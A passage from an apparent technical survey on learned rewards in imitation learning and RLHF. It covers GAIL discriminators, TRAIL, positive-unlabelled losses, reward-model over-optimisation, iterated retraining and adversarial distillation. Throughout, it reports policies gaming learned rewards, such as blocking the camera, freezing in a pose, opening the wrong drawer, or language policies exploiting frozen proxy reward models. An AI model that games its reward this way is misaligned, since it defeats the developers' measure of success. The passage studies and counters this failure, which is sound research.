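Stable training also doesn't guarantee a useful reward. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top ball game, GAIL's discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time. In theory, accuracy that low means the policy is close to matching the expert, yet the policy played badly. The discriminator had learned a relevant feature, since its scores tracked the distance between the player's peg and the ball in perfect rank order. But the scores varied so little that they gave the policy only a weak signal.

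Adversarial imitation learning can work without a reward formula. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Pineau and colleagues, 2020) uses a discriminator of the form p/(p + q), like that of Finn and colleagues. Here p is the probability of a sequence of actions under a second, learnable policy, and q is its probability under the current policy. Once the discriminator is trained, the second policy replaces the current one, with no reinforcement learning in between. *SR-Reward* (2025) keeps the reward but removes the discriminator, learning the reward from demonstrations alone.

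Language models usually receive one reward per answer, so they can't collect more rewards by writing longer answers. Rewarding each token separately could bring the problem back, because a longer answer would earn more if most of its tokens had positive rewards. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a discriminator to reward individual tokens and clips each reward to between −β and β, which limits the size of the rewards but not how many are positive.

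## Robot arms learning from camera images: discriminators that judge irrelevant features

For most of the simulated bodies trained by GAIL, the discriminator received a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. A camera image also shows the colour of the gripper, the lighting and every object on the table. The discriminator can use any of these details to tell the expert's frames from the policy's, even if the detail is irrelevant to the task, and the policy often can't change it.

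### How a better policy leads to a worse reward

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, traced GAIL's failures on camera images to the discriminator relying more on irrelevant features as the policy improves. Suppose every demonstration ends in success, and the expert's gripper is darker than the policy's. At first the policy always fails, so the discriminator can tell it from the expert perfectly by checking for success. Once the policy succeeds half the time, that check is right only 75% of the time, and at a 90% success rate it is right only 55% of the time. Checking the gripper's colour still works every time. Training the discriminator for accuracy therefore shifts its reliance from the task to the colour, until the policy's successes and failures get nearly the same low score.

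Żołna and colleagues suggest that spurious features may do more harm in robotics than in image generation, because a robot arm can't change the colour of its gripper or choose where the blocks start. An image GAN's generator controls every pixel, so it can remove a difference in colour between its images and real ones.

A discriminator may also find an easy shortcut in data other than camera images. In *KlaskTron-IL*, the expert never commanded more than 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL policy commanded exactly 1 metre per second on 99.65% of steps. The paper warns that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the discriminator's accuracy of only 55–60%, and a policy could learn to slow down anyway.

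### Early frames as a test for irrelevant features

Developers can't list every irrelevant feature in advance. Żołna and colleagues proposed task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL), which doesn't require such a list. It uses two constraining sets, one of expert frames and one of policy frames, that contain no information about skill. The simplest choice is the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm has done anything useful. If the discriminator can distinguish the expert's frames from the policy's in these sets, it must be using irrelevant features.

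The discriminator is trained to maximise

G(E, P) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(E₀, P₀)

G is the usual GAN discriminator objective. E and P are batches of expert and policy frames from whole episodes, and E₀ and P₀ are batches from the constraining sets. The factor in square brackets is 1 if the discriminator labels at least half of the constraining frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. While it is 1, the second term reverses the usual training on those frames, pushing the discriminator towards wrong labels until it does no better than chance. The gripper stays the same colour throughout an episode, so unlearning the colour on early frames also removes its effect on later scores. A lifted block doesn't appear in the early frames, so the discriminator can keep using it.

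TRAIL also ends an episode if the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median so far for ten steps in a row. The policy's data then rarely includes successful frames, so the discriminator can still use success to recognize the expert.

Early frames don't show every irrelevant feature, such as a shadow that falls across the table only when the arm reaches out. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable constraining sets may not exist for tasks in which the irrelevant differences change over time.

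### Recoloured grippers and extra blocks

"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, TRAIL, on two simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. The true score, used only for evaluation, was the number of steps out of 200 on which the task was complete. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all four main tasks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. Plain GAIL learned at most to lift a block, and behavioural cloning learned that only partly. GAIL with early stopping always did worse than TRAIL and failed completely at insertion, so TRAIL's constraining sets mattered as well as early stopping.

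In the next test, the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the policy's. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, even though training randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of every image. TRAIL still did better than the expert.

The test with extra blocks is more worrying because the expert's appearance had not changed. Żołna and colleagues added only a blue block and a green block that the arm had no reason to touch. GAIL's discriminator memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations and treated any other arrangement as a sign that the episode came from the policy. GAIL with early stopping did much better when the training episodes started from arrangements taken from the demonstrations, which confirms that memorisation was the cause.

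Another 25 demonstrations, held out of training, showed the same thing. The discriminator's scores for the training demonstrations approached 1, while those for the held-out demonstrations fell below 0.5. TRAIL's discriminator scored both groups about equally. This check would not reveal that a discriminator depends on gripper colour, just as testing on held-out photographs would not reveal that one detects JPEG compression.

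To test how much a policy can learn from a discriminator that has completely failed, the researchers gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every policy frame a reward of 0. Training replayed the demonstrations alongside the policy's own experience, so the policy could still learn which situations to aim for. It scored about half as much as TRAIL on plain lifting, but less than 5 out of 200 with the extra blocks. The constant reward that Kostrikov and colleagues tried had likewise produced a moderate score on an easy task.

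### Why restraining the discriminator is not enough

Gradient penalties, spectral normalisation and smaller networks all restrict a discriminator without specifying which features it should use. Żołna and colleagues argue that such methods cannot solve the problem in general. To reward lifting, a discriminator has to locate the red block in the image, and a restriction strong enough to stop it from locating the blue block would also stop it from locating the red one. If the irrelevant feature is easier to detect than the relevant one, as a gripper's colour is, a stronger restriction makes the problem worse, because the discriminator loses the relevant feature first.

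They also cite research on causality, which shows that when two explanations fit the data equally well, only a further assumption can decide between them. The constraining sets supply that assumption. A limit on information, like the bottleneck that Peng and colleagues used for simulated bodies, does not, because it treats information about the gripper's colour the same as information about the task.

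The experiments mostly support this argument. Spectral normalisation helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. The table gives the approximate best true score, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training, with and without random changes to the images.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
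| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, augmentation without constraining sets scored 30, constraining sets without augmentation scored 10, and the two together scored 180. Generic regularisation such as augmentation was therefore not enough on its own, but TRAIL needed it. One generic method, which combined early stopping with a small discriminator on top of an untrained, random image network, still beat behavioural cloning with the extra blocks, but it scored lower than TRAIL.

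### Two opposite errors on the same tasks

TRAIL addresses scores that are too low. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) studied both scores that are too low and scores that are too high on the same three simulated tasks. A two-legged walker had to move forward, and a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one block on another. The evaluators received only camera images, but the policies received exact positions from the simulator, so poor vision in the policy could not explain a failure.

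GAIL was trained on 50 expert demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. On the lifting task, its discriminator kept classifying the training demonstrations as successes but classified fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations that way as training went on. It had memorised its training demonstrations, as StyleGAN2's discriminator had memorised its training faces.

For the opposite error, they trained a reward model on recordings labelled with the true reward, then froze it. The recordings came from policies at every stage of training, from random movement to expert performance, but policies optimised against the model still found situations that it scored wrongly:

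- The walker held a walking pose without moving.
- In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object while the gripper was outside the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high.
- In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

Xu and Denil also trained several reward models from different random starting weights and used the lowest of their predictions. On the walking task, this ensemble did better than a single model at first, but the policy soon deteriorated. Taking the minimum helps only if at least one model gives a low score, and none of them was reliable in the situations the policy reached.

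### From negative to unlabelled data

GAIL's discriminator treats everything the policy does as a negative example, including its successes. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured the harm in a simple grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". The researchers used the true reward to remove successful episodes from the discriminator's negative examples, but the agent itself never received that reward. This cut the experience the agent needed by at least a factor of ten, while a straightforward version of GAIL solved none of the four levels.

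Usually nobody knows which episodes to remove. One solution from the same study is to pair each episode with a different instruction, because an agent that went to the yellow key has almost certainly failed if the instruction was to find a red ball. This works only when the agent has many possible goals.

Xu and Denil instead treat the policy's data as unlabelled, meaning an unknown mixture of successes and failures. Their method requires one number, the class prior η, which is the share of the policy's frames that are successes. The policy's average loss is then η times the average over its successes plus (1 − η) times the average over its failures. If its successes look like the expert's, the demonstrations can stand in for them, and the contribution of the failures follows by subtraction:

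(1 − η) · E_fail[−log(1 − D)] = E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)]

For example, suppose half the policy's frames are successes, and the discriminator gives successes a score of 0.9 and failures 0.1. The average of −log(1 − D) over the policy's frames is 1.204. Subtracting 1.151, which is half the average over the expert's frames, leaves 0.053, the contribution of the failures. The policy's successes no longer add to the loss, so the discriminator can't lower it by using irrelevant features to tell them from the expert's.

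A network that memorises the demonstrations can still defeat the subtraction. If it gives every demonstration 0.999 and every policy frame 0.001, the right-hand side comes to about −3.5, although an average loss can't be negative. Xu and Denil therefore use a version that limits this term, and the discriminator minimises

η · E_expert[−log D] + max(−β, E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)])

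When the difference falls below −β, Xu and Denil's algorithm reverses the gradient of that term, which lowers the scores of the demonstrations and raises those of the policy's frames. They set β to 0 in all but one of their experiments. TRAIL also reverses the loss when it detects overfitting, but it uses early frames to detect it, whereas Xu and Denil's algorithm uses an impossible value of the loss.

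With a frozen reward model r, they use the same loss to train a second network, the discriminator D, to learn where r is reliable. Its positive examples are the frames in the labelled recordings, where developers can check r's predictions, and the policy's frames are again unlabelled. The policy receives a reward of r(s) if D(s) is above 0.5 and zero otherwise. While r stays frozen, D keeps learning from the policy's latest behaviour, with no new reward labels.

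### How well it worked

In the imitation experiments, every method nearly matched the expert at walking. On the lifting task, GAIL without augmentation failed from the start. With the new loss, the policy reached near-expert performance and learned much faster than under GAIL with augmentation, and the discriminator continued to classify all the held-out demonstrations as successes. On the stacking task, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The policy trained with the new loss did much better but never reached the best possible performance. In the published 2020 version of the paper, Xu and Denil add that performance on both arm tasks tended to level off and eventually decline, so the new loss delayed overfitting but did not eliminate it.

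Results were better with frozen reward models. On the lifting task, the reward model alone gave scores well above the true reward. Adding a discriminator that treated the policy's frames as negative pushed the scores well below the true reward, and the policy did no better. Treating those frames as unlabelled gave the smallest errors, and the policy performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. This method also reached the best possible performance at stacking, where the version with negative frames started equally well but then declined.

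Xu and Denil then used irrelevant blocks of a different shape in the policy's training than in the recordings. Treating the policy's data as unlabelled still worked better than treating it as negative, both for imitation and for frozen reward models.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) compared the unlabelled-data loss with TRAIL on simulated arms that learned only from stored recordings. On a sliding task, TRAIL scored 224, the unlabelled-data loss 214, and generic regularisation alone 173. On a banana-stacking task, the unlabelled-data loss scored 257 and generic regularisation 232, but TRAIL scored only 178. Early frames are therefore not always a safe choice for the constraining sets. The unlabelled-data loss gave the best results overall.

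### Some outputs must already be good

The subtraction is valid only if the policy sometimes succeeds, its successes look like the expert's, and someone can estimate how common they are. At the start of training, a policy may never succeed, in which case any class prior η above zero is too high. The correct value rises as the policy improves. Xu and Denil acknowledged this but kept η fixed during each run.

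The effect of a wrong estimate follows from the loss. Write p for the distribution of the expert's frames and q for the policy's. If the policy produces every kind of expert frame often enough for the subtraction to make sense, the optimal score is

D* = η · p/q

This is the density ratio again, multiplied by the class prior. If half the policy's frames are successes and η is 0.5, successes score 1 and failures score 0. With η = 0.2, successes score 0.4, so all of them fall below a cutoff of 0.5. Setting η to 0.8 overstates the share of successes, and the correction for negative values pushes up the scores of failures. Xu and Denil found the same pattern on the lifting task. Low values of η made the discriminator classify everything as a failure, high values made it classify everything as a success, and 0.5 gave the best discriminator and the best policy.

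The average of D* over the policy's own frames is always η, whatever the true share of successes. Xu and Denil report that the share of policy frames classified as successes approached η by the end of training, but this is weak evidence that the estimate was right, because the loss itself pushes that share towards η.

They chose η by trial and error, settling on 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking in the imitation experiments. This is easy in a simulator that records successes. Without such a simulator, a developer would need another measure of success to choose η, but developers usually learn a reward because they have no good measure.

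Some evidence suggests that a rough estimate of η is enough. In the comparison on stored recordings, η was fixed at 0.5 although only about a quarter of the episodes succeeded. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) also reports that its results were not sensitive to the value. But both studies used fixed data, so the true share of successes did not change as the policy improved.

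A correct class prior sets how many of the policy's frames should count as successes, but not which ones. Xu and Denil point out that which frames count depends on what is easiest for the network to learn. If the policy's gripper is a different colour from the expert's, the policy's successes look different from the expert's, and the subtraction no longer cancels them exactly. Demonstrations may also contain failures. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) deals with this by reversing the roles, treating the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture and the policy's data as the positive examples.

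*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) also applies the idea to language models, treating a small model's sampled answers as unlabelled as that model learns from a larger one. The assumption is more plausible there than for an untrained robot, since a language model usually gives some good answers before reinforcement learning begins. However, the share of good answers varies greatly between prompts.

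### When success and failure rise together

Developers now often use large pretrained models to score robot recordings from images and a written instruction. These models still score some successes too low and some failures too high. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel and had not clearly put it down. Rewards that compare an image's embedding with the instruction's embedding have similar problems, which *MARVL* (2026) attributes partly to irrelevant visual details.

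Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, showed that a policy can exploit such a model even as its success rate rises. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from a frozen model called Robometer. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but failures in which the arm opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of success instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

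Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, ranking a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the arm achieved very little. Robometer ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why both outcomes became more common. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.4 more than other failures, and β is 0.4. Each then becomes e (about 2.7) times as common relative to the other failures. From the rates above, successes rise to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 25%. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if the reward model doesn't score them above successes, as long as it scores them above the failures they replace.

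Before training on a second task, stacking a red cube while ignoring a decoy, Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that the policy would exploit Robometer in one of three arrangements. Stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

Like TRAIL, their remedy removes irrelevant information. Before Robometer scores an episode, the simulator redraws every frame, putting any object the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, because it never appears to move. The table shows how policies trained in simulation performed on a real robot arm in 120 trials each.

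| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with redrawn frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The discriminator that Xu and Denil added to a frozen reward model would probably not have caught this failure. It withholds the reward in unfamiliar situations, and an arm pulling open a drawer looks familiar whichever drawer it is. Redrawing the frames needs no success labels, but it requires a simulator that can put each object back and an instruction that names every object that matters.

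## Reward models learned from human preferences: frozen or retrained

A policy trained against the frozen reward model Robometer opened the wrong drawer more and more often. If people had compared clips of both drawers during training, developers could have retrained the reward model to tell the drawers apart. Researchers have tested such retraining on Atari games and language models. It prevents much of the over-optimisation, but it needs new judgements for as long as training continues.

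### Atari agents whose feedback stopped early

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model at the same time, while people compared clips of the policy's play. For Atari games, they collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy at the start and the rest during training, at a rate that halved over roughly the first five million frames. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips would not outweigh new behaviour.

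"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether the timing of comparisons mattered by collecting all of them at the start of training. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons, 5,500 for each Atari game and 700 for each simulated robot, so human error could not affect the result. The agents did poorly. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and their rallies repeated the same moves endlessly. The paper's explanation is that the policy keeps reaching new situations, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early comparisons probably contained many lost points and few winning shots.

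The reward model in this test was frozen, but it had also learned only from bad play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested freezing without that limitation. Their agents began by imitating human demonstrations of nine games, then trained for 50 million steps with up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the run. For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent therefore trained from its first step on a reward model that had learned from every stage of play.

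That should have made learning easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

In most games, the frozen models' predictions had matched the true score well over stretches of 1,000 steps, though less well over 25. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that agents exploited rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. If a model gives a reward just before a valuable event, for example, an agent could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the event and backing away. Peng and colleagues had a similar result in their mazes, where a reward that was updated while it guided one policy could not train another once it was frozen.

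Loopholes also appeared when the reward model kept learning, but they did not last. Sometimes the score dropped while the predicted reward rose, but the score then recovered. The program picked clips for comparison at random, so once an exploit became common, clips showing it also appeared in the comparisons and lost. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen.

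New comparisons can correct a reward model only where it disagrees with the people who label the clips. In Pong and Breakout, the human labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference, so the policy could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. More comparisons from the same people would have taught the model the same preference.

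### Gold and proxy reward models

Collecting enough human judgements to measure over-optimisation precisely would be too expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then froze each proxy, optimised answers against it, and recorded the answers' proxy and gold scores.

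They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 nats (units of KL divergence) for 1,000 answers. The gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

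Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

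One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, the top answer described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Single questions are much noisier than the averages behind the curves, but the pothole's score shows that the gold model makes mistakes too. Experiments of this kind can't detect those mistakes because they only measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its training data.

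Gao and colleagues propose an explanation for the two parts of the curve. If the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and both the gold score and the noise follow a bell curve, then choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for high noise. When the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the gold score, three quarters of any gain in proxy score is a gain in gold score. This noise slows progress but never reverses it. They attribute most of the fall after the peak to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

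### A KL penalty that only stopped training earlier

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, as ending the run early would have. At any given distance, the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores by raising only the proxy score.

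They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far the policy moves in each update, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. In his textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance, but he cites no experiment for this. Where the penalty only stops training early, it is useful if developers know where the peak is. Without a gold model, they need new human judgements to find it.

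Gao and colleagues also worked out what their formula implies for repeated retraining. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

R(d) = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k. It doesn't change the α term, so losses from random noise remain. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round sum to the total. Under these assumptions, each round can gain as much as the first, so ten rounds could reach ten times the peak of one round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and left the question to later experiments.

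### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such an experiment. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters that had already learned from example answers. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters again took the place of human labellers. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
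2. The gold model labels the better answer in each pair.
3. A new proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, trains on the labelled pairs.
4. The policy trains against this proxy for 6,000 PPO steps while the proxy stays frozen.

Developers who use this loop must decide what to carry over from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues compared several options for the data, the reward model and the starting policy, usually running each combination eight times.

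| Carried between rounds | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; a sample of fixed size from all rounds; everything pooled | Pooling did best |
| Reward model | Newest only; average or lowest score of all models; one model with averaged weights | With small models, combining them did not clearly beat using the newest |
| Starting policy | Original policy; latest policy; a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point | Restarting from the original policy was most reliable |

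In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and turned negative once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from the original. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance with all three ways of handling the data. Pooling gave the highest scores, and its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

The comparison separates the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. A reward model trained only on the newest round held up far better than one trained only on the first, although each had 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement must come from which answers were compared. Quantity mattered as well, because a model trained on all 4,000 comparisons from four rounds beat one trained on a sample of 1,000 with the same mixture of old and new answers.

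More data may have helped partly because there was so little to start with. Gao and colleagues found that their proxy reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The two studies used different models, so this threshold may not apply to both, but 1,000 comparisons is a small set by either study's standards.

Old comparisons are probably also useful when the policy restarts from its original version, because it again passes through the kinds of answers it gave in earlier rounds. A reward model trained only on the newest answers has no labels for the early ones. It may also stop penalizing an old exploit, much as a GAN's discriminator can stop rejecting sevens once the generator has moved on to ones. Christiano and colleagues discarded old labels when they had more than 3,000, but they never restarted their policy.

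### Policies that do not recover

Continuing from the latest policy did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, although it looks more efficient than restarting, which throws away everything the policy has learned, including real improvements. The policy over-optimised in each of the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The same way of choosing data, combined with a restart, improved in every round.

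A better reward model can lower the score of bad behaviour, but training can only reinforce better answers if the policy produces them. Wolf and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery to the small variety in a policy's answers after long optimisation. The toy example with types A and B ended the same way, with a policy that no longer produced any A to reward.

The blended start moves the starting point for the next round only part of the way towards the latest policy. Its average score rose steadily, but it could not recover the runs that had over-optimised most. It did substantially better with a larger reward model of 160 million parameters. The larger model also helped the methods that average several reward models' scores or take the lowest, and by the fourth round these methods nearly matched pooling.

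When data were pooled and the policy restarted each round, the gap between the average proxy and gold scores shrank, but by less each time. For most methods, the gains had faded after about three rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts equal gains each round. It assumes that the policy's distances add up across rounds, which they don't when the policy restarts, so this setup doesn't test the formula directly. Continuing from the latest policy is closer to the assumption, and those results fell much further short of the prediction.

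Wolf and colleagues found that some over-optimisation remained after four rounds, whichever options they chose. Average scores partly hid it, because two reward models can agree on average while disagreeing about the highest-scoring answers, which a policy learns to produce. They therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the mismatch grew again once the policy had moved far from the answers in the training data.

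More rounds of retraining might not remove it. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem showing that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model. The theorem requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO does not meet this condition in general, because a slight change in the rewards can make a very different answer the best one.

### When retraining does not correct the error

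In this loop, the policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns, but ordinary training ignores this influence. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can then reinforce the errors it should correct. They calculated the gradient that a policy would follow if training took the reward model's next update into account. It contains an extra term, which in a simplified form changes the reward for an answer y by an amount proportional to

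−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

Here U is the answer's true quality and ∇r is the gradient of its score with respect to the reward model's weights. The term penalises answers that the reward model overrates, because a correct label would soon lower their scores. Metz and colleagues' unrolled GANs use the same idea.

In a test with a small neural network as the reward model, the policy at first approached the best possible output and then drifted away, even though retraining continued. With the extra term, the policy reached the best output and stayed there. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences, and ordinary retraining worked substantially better with a larger one. A model that is too small can probably correct its scores for the newest outputs only by making its scores for others worse.

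Gauthier and colleagues also trained a language model with a billion parameters and had another model compare its answers with those from ordinary retraining. When the correction used the labeller's true preferences, the new method won 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. Developers would not have those preferences for every candidate answer, so a practical version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in its last update. This version won 55%, and nearly half of all its comparisons were ties. Only the final layer of the reward model was trained, which limits its capacity and makes the kind of failure they describe more likely. Their result is a reason to use a large enough reward model, but it is weak evidence that retraining often backfires in practice.

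### What fresh labels cost

A GAN can retrain its discriminator after every batch because the labels only record whether each sample is real or generated, which is already known. Training a reward model requires someone to judge which of two outputs is better. The source of the outputs doesn't determine that, and in Wolf and colleagues' experiment both answers came from the same policy.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same run cost about $25. Comparing two long answers from a language model takes much longer than comparing two clips of Pong, and the comparison may need an expert.

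Labels also arrive slowly. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human labelers, people labeled a batch about every six hours, and the agent took around 1.2 million steps in that time. Wolf and colleagues' policy trained for 6,000 steps between updates to its reward model, even though a program supplied the labels. A retrained reward model is therefore still frozen most of the time, and a policy can exploit it between updates. Pooling old comparisons requires no new labels, but each round's reward model takes longer to train than the last.

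Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to retrain without any new labels. They reuse the original comparisons but give each one a weight of

w = [π_now(y₁) · π_now(y₂)] / [π_old(y₁) · π_old(y₂)]

where y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, π_old is the policy that wrote them, and π_now is the current policy. Comparisons between answers that the current policy is more likely to give therefore count for more. On a summarisation task, two such retrainings raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model.

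The weights may explain little of this improvement. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001, so a pair of answers that has become a million times more likely counts at most about 1.4% more. Their method also resets the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each retraining. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training scored 59.6%, resetting the reference point without retraining the reward model scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. Resetting the reference point alone therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement. Reweighting also cannot add a label for an exploit that never appeared in the original comparisons.

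*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another way to save resources, which uses information from the policy to make small updates to the reward model during training.

Ibarz and colleagues added 1,000 comparisons without asking people to label them. They paired each clip from the agent's early play with a clip from a human demonstration and automatically marked the demonstration as better. GAIL's discriminator also learns from the assumption that demonstrations are better than the agent's behavior. The extra labels improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent rarely finds rewards by chance. They made results worse in Breakout, where the human player had never used the game's best strategy, tunneling through the bricks to bounce the ball behind the wall.

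## Language model distillation with a discriminator as the reward

Unlike a reward model, a discriminator can be retrained without new human judgements. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used one to train a text generator in *SeqGAN*. They treated the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score for a finished text as its reward. To score an unfinished text, they sampled several completions and averaged their scores. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry took 54% of SeqGAN's poems for human work, compared with 60% of real poems and 42% of poems from an ordinary generator, trained by maximum likelihood to predict the next word of real text.

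Such tests did not measure variety. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a generator could get a perfect quality score by repeating one good sentence. They also found that ordinary models could beat the GANs at a lower temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely words. On a common synthetic test, where lower scores are better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of three later text GANs scored 6.91. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1 but 5.50 at 0.4. Across the whole range of temperatures, ordinary models offered a better trade-off between quality and variety. Most of the official GAN code was also prone to extreme mode collapse. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap but did not clearly close it.

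### Imitating GPT-5 from its answers alone

Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues (2025) returned to this idea with much stronger generators in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They distilled GPT-5-Chat into small open models, which means they trained the small models (the students) to imitate GPT-5-Chat (the teacher). OpenAI sells GPT-5's answers but not the probabilities behind them, so developers usually fine-tune the student on a collection of the teacher's answers. Like behavioural cloning, this never trains the student on its own mistakes.

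Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) adds a discriminator. It starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a single score D. It then learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt by minimising

−log σ(D(y_teacher) − D(y_student))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, as in R3GAN, with the teacher's answer always marked as the better one.

Training starts with a warm-up, a single pass through 200,000 prompts. The student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart. Two more passes then repeat three steps:

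1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt.
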